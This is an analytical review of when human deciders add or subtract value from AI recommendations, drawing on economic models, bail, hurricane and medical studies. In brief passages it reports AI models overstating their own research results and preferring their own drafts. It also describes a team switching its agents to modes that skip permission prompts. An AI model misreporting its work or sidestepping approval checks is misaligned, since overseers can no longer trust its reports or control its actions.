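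The result depends on some strong assumptions. Gans admits that the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive people draws on stereotypes and in a sense lacks foundation. If AI were also better than people at judging unfamiliar markets, but managers still distrusted it there, firms would lose a lot by keeping managers in charge. The formula also assumes that managers are as likely to ignore a good recommendation as a bad one. If they mostly ignored the bad ones, letting AI advise them could be worth more than letting it decide.

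The model also leaves out the time people spend making decisions. This matters because decisions with plenty of data are often frequent. Gans suggests that a global retailer could leave managers in formal control of its inventory, since they would readily accept the AI's analysis. But if the retailer restocks 100,000 products a week and a manager needs one minute to approve each order, approval takes about 1,670 hours a week, or the full working time of about 42 people. The retailer would be paying them to exercise very little judgement, since they would accept nearly every order.

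Gans suggests that an AI may need formal authority at first, to overcome distrust, and could become an adviser as its successes make people willing to follow it. Most organisations would do the reverse, trying the AI as an adviser and giving it authority once it had proved itself. Gans's approach would produce evidence faster, but the organisation would have to take its biggest risk when it knew least about the AI.

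### Decisions that are few, slow and hard to check

Volume and delay, which hurt the claims office most in the opening comparison, hardly matter for the largest decisions. Suppose a manufacturer spends 60 working days studying where to build a factory, two days getting the board's approval and 500 days building it. If AI cuts the study to one day, the project takes 503 days with the board's approval and 501 without it, compared with 562 before. Advisory use therefore saves 59 of the 61 days that the company could save, or 97%. Some large decisions are more urgent, such as a takeover bid with a deadline, but even then a board can often meet within hours.

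For such decisions, the share of the AI's value that is captured depends almost entirely on how well people use its advice, which is very hard to measure. Suppose a board makes twelve large decisions a year and gets 60% of them right, and an AI would get 70% right. Even if the board knew its own success rate exactly, a conventional statistical test would need about 180 of the AI's decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 15 years, and the company would have replaced the AI many times by then.

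This is a limited argument for keeping the board in charge. The directors have no good evidence that the AI would do better alone, and a large mistake might be impossible to undo. But they also have no evidence that their own changes to its recommendations help. A rival that handed such decisions to an AI would be gambling, and it might take decades to find out whether the gamble had worked.

### Who benefits from advice

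Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a randomised trial with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They gave a random subset access to a business assistant that ran on GPT-4. Those with access could ask it whatever they liked and chose what to do with its advice, and the researchers measured the effect on their revenues and profits. The trial is unusually relevant because most experiments with AI advice use short tasks that have a right answer.

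The average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it. Those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The difference between the effects on the two groups, more than 0.2 standard deviations, is more certain than the estimate for either group.

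Otis and colleagues trace the gap between stronger and weaker owners to which pieces of advice they put into practice. The weaker owners did not ask worse questions or receive worse advice. Harvard Business School's AI Institute asks whether someone who gets five ideas from AI and picks the wrong one is better off than with no AI at all. Suppose four of the ideas would each raise profits by 5% and the fifth would cut them by 20%. Someone who picks at random from this list gains nothing on average, while a good judge gains 5% and someone drawn to the fifth idea loses 20%.

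The main objection to the view that most of the gain comes from analysis is that an analysis has no value until someone acts on it. If only good judges of advice can benefit, the people who most need help may get none. The trial can't show what share of the possible gain the owners captured, because no group let the AI run the business. The AI might have chosen among its own suggestions better than the weaker owners did, or just as badly. The trial also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A current model might give so few bad suggestions that choosing well would matter less.

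The usual reply is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman point out that it took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. A good adviser can likewise explain a plan that its client could never have devised. They require their AI adviser to show how a decision would improve something the client can understand, such as market share. Their AI chief executive, by contrast, might follow a strategy as hard to explain as a queen sacrifice in chess whose only justification is a vast tree of moves and replies, so its users would have to trust it blindly.

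The reply works well for a proof or a piece of software but less well for strategy, because Barak and Edelman define long-term decisions as ones that nobody can assess with confidence in advance. The Kenyan owners could presumably understand a suggestion to cut their prices or advertise more, but they could not tell from that alone whether it would work in their town.

A better reply is that delegation requires judgement too. An owner who can't tell good advice from bad still has to decide which AI to trust, what to ask of it and when to take back control. This is easier when the decision comes up often. A shopkeeper who can't assess an individual stock order can still see, after a few months, that the shop runs out of goods less often when the AI does the ordering. In that case, delegation may well suit a poor judge better than advice. But a shopkeeper who moves to new premises once in ten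 years has no such record, and letting the AI choose the premises takes as much faith as following its advice.

Organisations can also choose who decides, which the Kenyan owners could not. A company can give its AI advisers to the managers with the best records and let those managers make more of the decisions. If the estimates for the two groups are right, this could turn an average effect of about zero into a large gain without giving the AI any authority.

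### What a human selector adds

Whether a person should choose among an AI's suggestions also depends on how well the AI can choose among them itself. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) puts the average score of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 65%, judged by the standards Epoch applies to people.

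A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities. A model could fall short by doing weak work throughout, by doing good work but failing to pick out the key findings, or by preferring its own output to better work by people.

If models do select badly, for example by preferring their own drafts to better ones, the case for a human decider would be stronger, because advisory use leaves selection to a person. Epoch's test of whether AI could discover a new machine-learning technique without help hints at such a weakness. The models' best attempts produced only 15% of the improvement that human researchers had achieved, and Owen and Bye (2026) warn in the subtitle of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI "will claim otherwise".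 A manager who relied on an AI's own account of its results could be badly misled.

Epoch's tests show that a person could improve the AI's work, but they don't show how much people improve it in practice, because the models worked alone and no one edited their output. The graders were also specialists who do the same work every day, so they were probably much better judges than the weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya.

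In another AI project, people made most of the final choices. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team used AI agents to help build an AI model of the same name, drawing on 769 task records from 56 participants. Team members reported who had proposed each method and who had made the final choice. AI proposed 64.6% of the methods, but people made the final choice in 85.5% of cases and AI did so in 9.2%. People also chose 93.4% of the goals.

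The team also gained a great deal from AI while keeping these choices. Participants judged that a third of the completed tasks would have been impossible without it, and people still chose the final goal in 95% of those tasks. People did not approve every step, and over four weeks the median number of actions an agent took per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5. The project therefore resembles the software company with a thousand AI agents and ten approvers more than a hospital where a doctor signs every diagnosis.

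These figures describe practice and provide little evidence about value. Nobody let the AI's preferred method stand in a random half of the cases to see whether the results were worse. The records rely on the participants' own accounts, and people may overstate how much they decided. A person who "selects" the only method on offer also counts as having made the final choice, even if they knew too little to reject it.

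The difficulties people reported are the best hint that they contributed something. In 588 tasks where something went wrong, work resumed after human help in 76% of cases and after the agent recovered by itself in 23%. People mostly helped by explaining the context, diagnosing the fault or changing the method, and they took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. The team evidently knew things that the agents didn't, but this doesn't show that it needed the final say. A person can supply missing information without having a veto, and an AI with full authority could ask for it.

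Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, doubts that the division between advising and deciding can last. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he imagines a chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, and asks when the executive's role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". In Gans's model, advice works best in this same situation. As r approaches one, advice captures the whole gain because the manager has stopped disagreeing, and most of the real authority has passed to the AI.

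The Atria Dawn team similarly fears becoming reviewers who can only say yes, since each choice now rests on more work than one person can inspect closely. Many of its researchers had already switched their agents to modes that don't ask for permission, so that long runs would not stall waiting for an answer. The team says the limits of the agents' authority were set by convenience rather than by a deliberate decision.

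## Whether a human decider makes AI recommendations better or worse

Human reviewers affect accuracy only when they override the AI's recommendations, and each override can correct a mistake or create one. Whether overrides improve accuracy overall depends on how good the AI is, what the reviewer knows that the AI doesn't, and how much effort the reviewer makes after seeing the AI's answer.

### When overrides pay

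When a decision has two options, such as whether to approve a loan, a reviewer who overrides the AI either corrects an error or introduces one. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. For example, if 900 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are right, and a reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, 900 + 30 − 45 = 885 decisions are right, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

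This reviewer isn't careless. They reject 30% of the wrong recommendations and only 5% of the right ones, so they are six times as likely to reject a wrong one. That is not enough, because there are nine times as many right ones. If the AI is right in a fraction a of cases, and the reviewer rejects a fraction c of its errors and a fraction f of its correct recommendations, overrides help when

c / f > a / (1 − a)

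The right-hand side rises steeply as the AI improves. The table shows what the same reviewer does to better and worse AI systems.

| AI alone | Errors caught per 1,000 | Correct recommendations rejected per 1,000 | Accuracy with reviewer | c / f needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 35 | 75.5% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 82.0% | 4 |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 3 | 49.5 | 94.4% | 99 |

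The reviewer improves decisions until the AI is right about 86% of the time and makes them worse after that, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. In practice, reviewers may reject fewer recommendations as they come to trust a better AI, which would limit the harm. But the AI's remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

With more than two options the condition is stricter, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The same problem arises in advanced chess, where human mistakes increasingly decided games as the programs improved. If a program's move is best 999 times in 1,000, a player who overrides it has to be at least 999 times as likely to reject a bad move as a good one to avoid doing worse than the program.

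Counting right and wrong decisions can mislead when some errors do far more harm than others. The reviewer who catches 30 errors and creates 45 is still worth having if the average error they catch would have done more than 1.5 times as much harm as the average error they create. Suppose that missing a tumour is 20 times as harmful as ordering a needless follow-up scan. When the AI calls a scan clear, a radiologist should order the follow-up if the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 21. These overrides can do more good than harm even if 19 out of 20 are mistaken. When the AI flags a scan, the radiologist should clear it only if more than 95% sure the AI is wrong.

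However, the hospital can make the AI account for how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm, by having it flag every scan with more than a 1 in 21 chance of a tumour. The radiologist can then improve on the AI only by using information it lacks, since caring more about missed tumours no longer helps. Such a threshold is harder to set for rare disasters, because nobody can estimate their odds and harm well. A reviewer who stops one ruinous trade in ten years may be worth the expense even if all their other overrides block good trades.

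### New information and its misuse

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the model of people who count some evidence twice, also gives a general account of when advice helps:

benefit of advice = value of the new information − penalty for misusing it

The value of the new information is how much the advice would reduce a person's error if they used it perfectly. The penalty is how far their actual decisions fall short of perfect use. The equation is exact when error is measured by its square, and for some related measures.

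New information can be worth more in combination than alone. In the paper's example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has about a 6.5% chance of having it, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both examine the patient and both flag the disease, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. At the other extreme, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very accurate and still add almost nothing to what the expert already knows.

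The paper's formulas show how the two terms change as AI improves. For example, suppose a buyer forecasts demand for a shop. The average squared error is 1 with no information and 0.5 with the buyer's own knowledge. The buyer already knows two-thirds of what the AI knows, but treats all of it as new.

| AI's information, relative to the buyer's | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse | Error with advice | Error of AI alone |
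|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times as much | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.510 | 0.833 |
| The same amount | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| 1.4 times as much | 0.085 | 0.041 | 0.456 | 0.417 |

The weak AI makes the buyer do slightly worse, because the penalty exceeds the small benefit the AI adds. When the AI is as well informed as the buyer, the two do better together than either does alone. The shop would do better to let the strongest AI forecast by itself, and using it only for advice captures just 53% of the possible gain.

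In this model, AI alone beats a person with AI advice only because people misuse the advice. But correcting the misuse would add little in the last row. The AI has 93% of the buyer's information there, so a buyer who combined the evidence perfectly would have an error of 0.415, compared with the AI's 0.417. To keep people useful, the paper suggests training AI to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new evidence from old. The paper leaves measuring overlap to future work, so nobody can yet say which real jobs correspond to which row.

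### What advice does to effort

Both calculations assume that the reviewer's knowledge is fixed. But in the model by Athey and colleagues, people gather less information when they have an AI to fall back on. In the earlier example from that model, advice did harm when the employee and the organisation wanted rather different things, but it can also do harm when their interests are close.

Let E be the probability that the AI finds the organisation's best project, which is worth 1. The employee finds out what the projects are worth with probability e, at a personal cost of e²/2, and then prefers one worth α = 0.8 to the organisation. If the employee is in charge, they choose their favourite when they are informed and otherwise accept the AI's suggestion, so the organisation earns

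e × α + (1 − e) × E

If the AI is in charge, the employee's choice matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the organisation earns

E + (1 − E) × e × α

Suppose the employee values the organisation's best project and their own favourite equally, at 1 (β = 1 in the model). Being informed then benefits them only when the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − E. They raise their effort until its marginal cost, e, equals this expected benefit, so e = 1 − E under both arrangements.

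| AI reliability (E) | Employee's effort (e) | Employee decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 0.80 | n/a |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.728 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.908 |

When the AI's reliability is 0.9, using it as an adviser raises the organisation's earnings by 0.09 and letting it decide raises them by 0.108, so advice captures about 83% of the gain from delegation. At 0.6, both arrangements earn less than the organisation did without AI, because the employee finds a good project only 40% of the time instead of every time, and the AI doesn't make up for the loss. Delegation raises earnings only when reliability is above 0.75, and advice only when it is above 0.80.

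The question of who decides matters less here than the loss of effort. It affects the outcome only when the employee and the AI both have an answer, which at a reliability of 0.9 happens 9% of the time, and the employee's choice is then worth 0.2 less. The difference is therefore 0.018, and in general it is (1 − α) × E × (1 − E), which is never more than 0.05 in this example. (Athey and colleagues print (1 − α)(1 − 2E), which is how fast the difference changes as E rises, and not the difference itself.)

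In some cases, the organisation in the model does better if it deliberately weakens the AI. It might choose one that is less reliable than it could be, or one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, so that the employee keeps looking for something better. Paying people for careful work seems a more natural remedy, but the model doesn't include bonuses. It also leaves out the value to the organisation of the time its employee saves. If employees spend that time on other useful work, even an AI with a reliability of 0.6 might be worth having.

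### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

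The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
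|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which would explain the pattern.

For the hotel reviews, advice captured 14 of the 18 points that full delegation would have gained, or 78%. Across all the experiments in which the AI was better, advice improved people's performance by 0.74 standard deviations and left them 0.54 below the AI, so they captured roughly a little under 60% of the possible gain. Effects from such different tasks don't add up exactly, so the true average could be noticeably higher or lower.

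These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the experiments predate current AI. About 85% of the measurements came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In the few where people wrote or designed something, people and AI together seemed to do slightly better than either alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is also a demanding test, because the better one is identified after the results are in, while an organisation has to choose beforehand.

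Participants also had little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were shown the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. With feedback, people and AI together did about 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it about 0.17 worse, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

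The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. The combination was about 0.30 ahead with explanations and feedback, and 0.31 behind with explanations alone. This suggests that explanations help only when people can check them against results. But no study had assigned feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 measurements came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Feedback on many real decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, is also slow and incomplete.

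More recent AI leaves less for people to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online on questions about general and specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI answered 68.9% correctly, and a majority vote of the people answered 49.9% correctly. The majority vote was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even always choosing the better of the two answers would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

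The actual gain was much smaller. The best rule for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%, an improvement of 0.4 points, and the study was far too small to tell whether that improvement was real. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when it needed help.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the AI was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the AI had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The 5.3-point rise on questions it had got wrong could have been chance. People had mainly become better at accepting the AI's correct answers, which can bring their accuracy up to the AI's level but not above it. Experts might have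 caught more of its errors, particularly on the specialist questions.

### Who should decide which cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) is about which cases people should decide and what the AI should tell them. The study's participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

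In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability for each one. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but the two differed greatly at some probabilities. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, which is no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had copied it.

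Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict how well other arrangements would work. They assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the rule that decides which cases and probabilities reach them. This assumption let them search for the best arrangement without testing every candidate. In the second stage, they had new participants each work under the same five arrangements.

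| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |

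Advisory use gained 3.4 points over people alone, and full delegation to the AI would have gained 4.4, so advice captured about 77% of that gain. Selective automation gained about 6 points, more than full delegation. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's probability in view, and 20 seconds under selective automation with advice, counting statements the AI decided as zero seconds.

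Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, advising people on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could have been chance. This is because the AI was unsure about the remaining cases. Its probabilities for them lay between about 0.33 and 0.69, and people's accuracy hardly varied with the probability they saw. The AI's advice could have helped people most in the cases where it was confident, but they tended to follow it too little there.

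Participants did so mainly because they trusted themselves too much, not because they distrusted the AI. When they called a statement certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if participants had not given their own information too much weight, but by only 0.1 if they had not given the AI's slightly too little. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Telling people how good the AI is may therefore help professionals more than amateurs.

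Effort also fell, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts, but much less than in the worked example. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 0.5. But across all statements, seeing the AI's probability reduced effort by only about 10% and had little effect on the quality of the information people gathered.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They reran only the AI's part and assumed people would respond to each probability as they had in 2024.

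| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of AI and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases people decide in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People advised by GPT-4o are estimated to do slightly better than GPT-4o alone. With the newer model, people with advice do 3.4 points worse than the AI alone, although advice still captures about four-fifths of the AI's gain over people without it. The best mix beats full delegation by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, which might not cover the cost of employing the people. These figures may also understate the newer model's performance, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked involved statements that the database had labelled wrongly or that were ambiguous.

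The experiment used ordinary people who spent less than a minute on each statement and had little information that the AI lacked. A loan officer who has met the applicant, or a manager who knows that a supplier is in trouble, could add more. But the experiment gives little reason to expect that an organisation would get this contribution by having them approve every case.

### Judges and hurricane forecasters

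Bail judges have information of their own because they see defendants in person. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large US city where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. The algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judge decides. Judges are legally required to consider only these risks, so their decisions have a clear standard to meet.

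Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges face similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this similarity to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of people. Holding that share fixed matters because a judge who detains almost everyone will see little misconduct regardless of skill.

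Judges raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%, by overriding the algorithm. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

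A city could therefore do better than either full automation or its current practice by letting only its best judges override the algorithm. It would have to identify them from their records, because experience, politics and demographics hardly distinguished them, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Bail judges decide enough cases for their records to show who is best, unlike the board that makes twelve decisions a year. But the algorithm was a risk score that the city was using between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. A current AI that could read the notes from a defendant's interview might have some of the information that set the best judges apart.

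Hurricane forecasting allows a comparison between an up-to-date AI model's own predictions and the forecasts people issue after consulting it. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Its forecasters study that model alongside others and then decide what to publish.

AI alone predicted storm tracks better than the official forecasts did. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% five days ahead, and was better at most lead times for the second year in a row. It was only about as good as the official forecasts at predicting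 storm strength. The best strength forecasts came from a formula that combines several models and corrects their biases as it goes, with no forecaster adjusting the result.

These figures don't show how much of AI's value the forecasters captured, because there is no record of what they would have predicted without it. The forecasters may also have had good reason to depart from the model. A model's predicted track can shift back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a steadier forecast. Lowry explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency.

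Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows how this can help. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compiled the figures and judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Averaging the model's last few runs would also make its track steadier, so steadiness alone may not require a person. But the average would respond late when a storm really did turn, so a forecaster who could tell a real turn from a temporary jump in the forecasts could still improve on it.

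## Evidence from medicine

Unlike the hurricane forecasts, several medical trials provide enough data to calculate a captured share, because they scored physicians alone, physicians with AI, and AI alone on the same kind of case. These shares range from 11% to 91%. Trials in working clinics have rarely let AI decide alone, so most can't be used to calculate a captured share, but they show how AI advice affects real patients.

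### Physicians and AI on written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested 50 US physicians on up to six vignettes (written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results). All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also consult GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had written each answer. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so consulting it captured 2 of the 18 points that delegating the cases to it would have gained, or 11%. The trial dates from late 2023 and is now mostly of historical interest, but it set off much of the later research.

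In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 other physicians on the same six vignettes with the same scoring. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while others answered first and then revised. The mean score was 75% without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician went first.

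The published paper gives three scores for AI alone: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 87% appears to be the mean, so it is the right one to compare with the physicians' means. With that score, the captured share is 83% when the AI goes first and 58% when the physician does. Using 90% instead would lower the shares to 67% and 47%.

A table accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes a similar study by McDuff and colleagues, in which twenty physicians diagnosed 302 difficult published cases. The right diagnosis was among the ten listed as most likely in 44.4% of cases when physicians worked without AI, 51.7% when they used a medical version of Google's PaLM 2 model, and 59.1% when the model worked alone.

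Goh also led a trial on management, the choice of tests and treatment. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five vignettes, each presented in stages. Physicians averaged 35.7% without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

| Task and arrangement | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Captured share |
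|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with an ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Ten likeliest diagnoses | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Diagnosis, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Diagnosis, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Management with an ordinary chatbot | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

Physicians with AI never scored higher than AI alone, although in the last three rows the difference could have been chance.

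### Why the shares differ

Physicians using AI did better in the later of the two trials that shared vignettes. The improvement must have come mainly from how they used the AI, or from which physicians took part. A better AI can't explain it, because GPT-4's median score was 92% in the earlier trial and 89.5% in the later one. Physicians without AI also did about equally well in both trials.

One possible explanation is that the physicians in the earlier trial asked poor questions. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with instructions the researchers had refined, while the physicians had to write their own. Everett and colleagues had everyone paste in the whole case and showed them how. However, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of physicians' chat logs that found no link between how they questioned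 the AI and their scores. Those who pasted in the entire case did no better than those who typed summaries or brief searches.

The comparison that Everett's system displayed may have mattered more. The system showed physicians a criticism of each diagnosis, whereas physicians using an ordinary chatbot can glance at its answer and keep their own. Everett's physicians were also more used to AI. Only six of the 70 had never used such a program, while nine of the 25 physicians given GPT-4 in the earlier trial had used one once or never.

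Some of the later improvement may have nothing to do with AI. Everett and colleagues had no separate control group and instead compared physicians' revised answers with their initial ones. A second look at a case might raise a physician's score without any advice, and people who know they can revise may put less effort into their first answers.

The order also affected the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. GPT-4 was told to finish its own analysis before considering theirs, but its analysis was not reliably independent. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not been given them. The physicians were partly getting their own opinion back, which would reduce the new information in the advice. A hospital could avoid this by running the AI on the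 case alone and showing its analysis after the physician has answered.

The captured share in the management trial is high partly because its denominator, GPT-4's lead over the unaided physicians, was only 8 points. The scoring may also have helped the assisted physicians. Graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduces the estimated benefit of GPT-4 to the physicians from 6.5 points to 3.7. GPT-4's own score probably benefited from length too, so the effect on the captured share is unclear. The physicians with AI also took about two minutes longer per case.

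### How much weight the shares can bear

Researchers scored only 18 answers from AI alone in Goh's diagnostic trial, 30 in Everett's and 25 in the management trial. In the diagnostic trial, GPT-4 scored an estimated 16 points higher than unaided physicians, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. Even if the physicians' 2-point benefit from advice were exactly right, the share of GPT-4's lead that they captured could be anything from 7% to 100%. In the management trial, the interval for the AI's lead runs from −0.7 to 15.4 points, so delegation might have gained nothing. Running the AI more often on the same cases would show how consistent it is, but five or six cases can't represent a physician's work.

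Medians are a further problem because the captured share is based on the average gain. Everett and colleagues found that AI mainly prevented very low scores, and preventing a few of these could raise the average considerably without changing the median. This seems to matter little in Goh's diagnostic trial, because the adjusted differences of 2 and 16 points give a share of 12.5%.

The vignettes are a bigger problem. Before anyone could write one, a clinician had to talk to the patient, examine them and decide which details mattered. "AI alone" therefore means AI after a clinician has done much of the work, so the trials probably overstate the gain from delegation. Vignettes also leave out information that only the physician would have, such as how ill a patient looks, and that information is one of the better reasons to have a physician decide.

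Finally, these shares were measured with old AI models. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also reports results for OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 97% on diagnosis and 89% on management, while physicians scored 74% and 34%. The human scores match the medians in Goh's trials, so the tests appear to be the same. Physicians advised by o1 would have to score 84% on management to capture 91% of its lead. If they scored 41%, the median with GPT-4, they would capture about 13%. The actual share is probably somewhere in between, but none of the trials in the table used a model as good as o1, and o1 is itself two years old.

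### Advice in working clinics

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large language model's advice that looks good on paper also looks good to someone who has seen the patient. At two clinics in Nigeria, 21 community health workers interviewed patients and wrote care plans, then revised them after feedback from the model. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, and later judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The health workers did not treat anyone, so the experiment put no patients at risk.

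The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes on some of these patients preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own. The feedback led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add anaemia and urinary infection tests that came back negative.

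The AI made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Giving the AI the physician's record of the symptoms improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physician's. In this setting, delegating the decision to the AI might have gained very little, so little would have been lost even if the workers captured only a small share of that gain.

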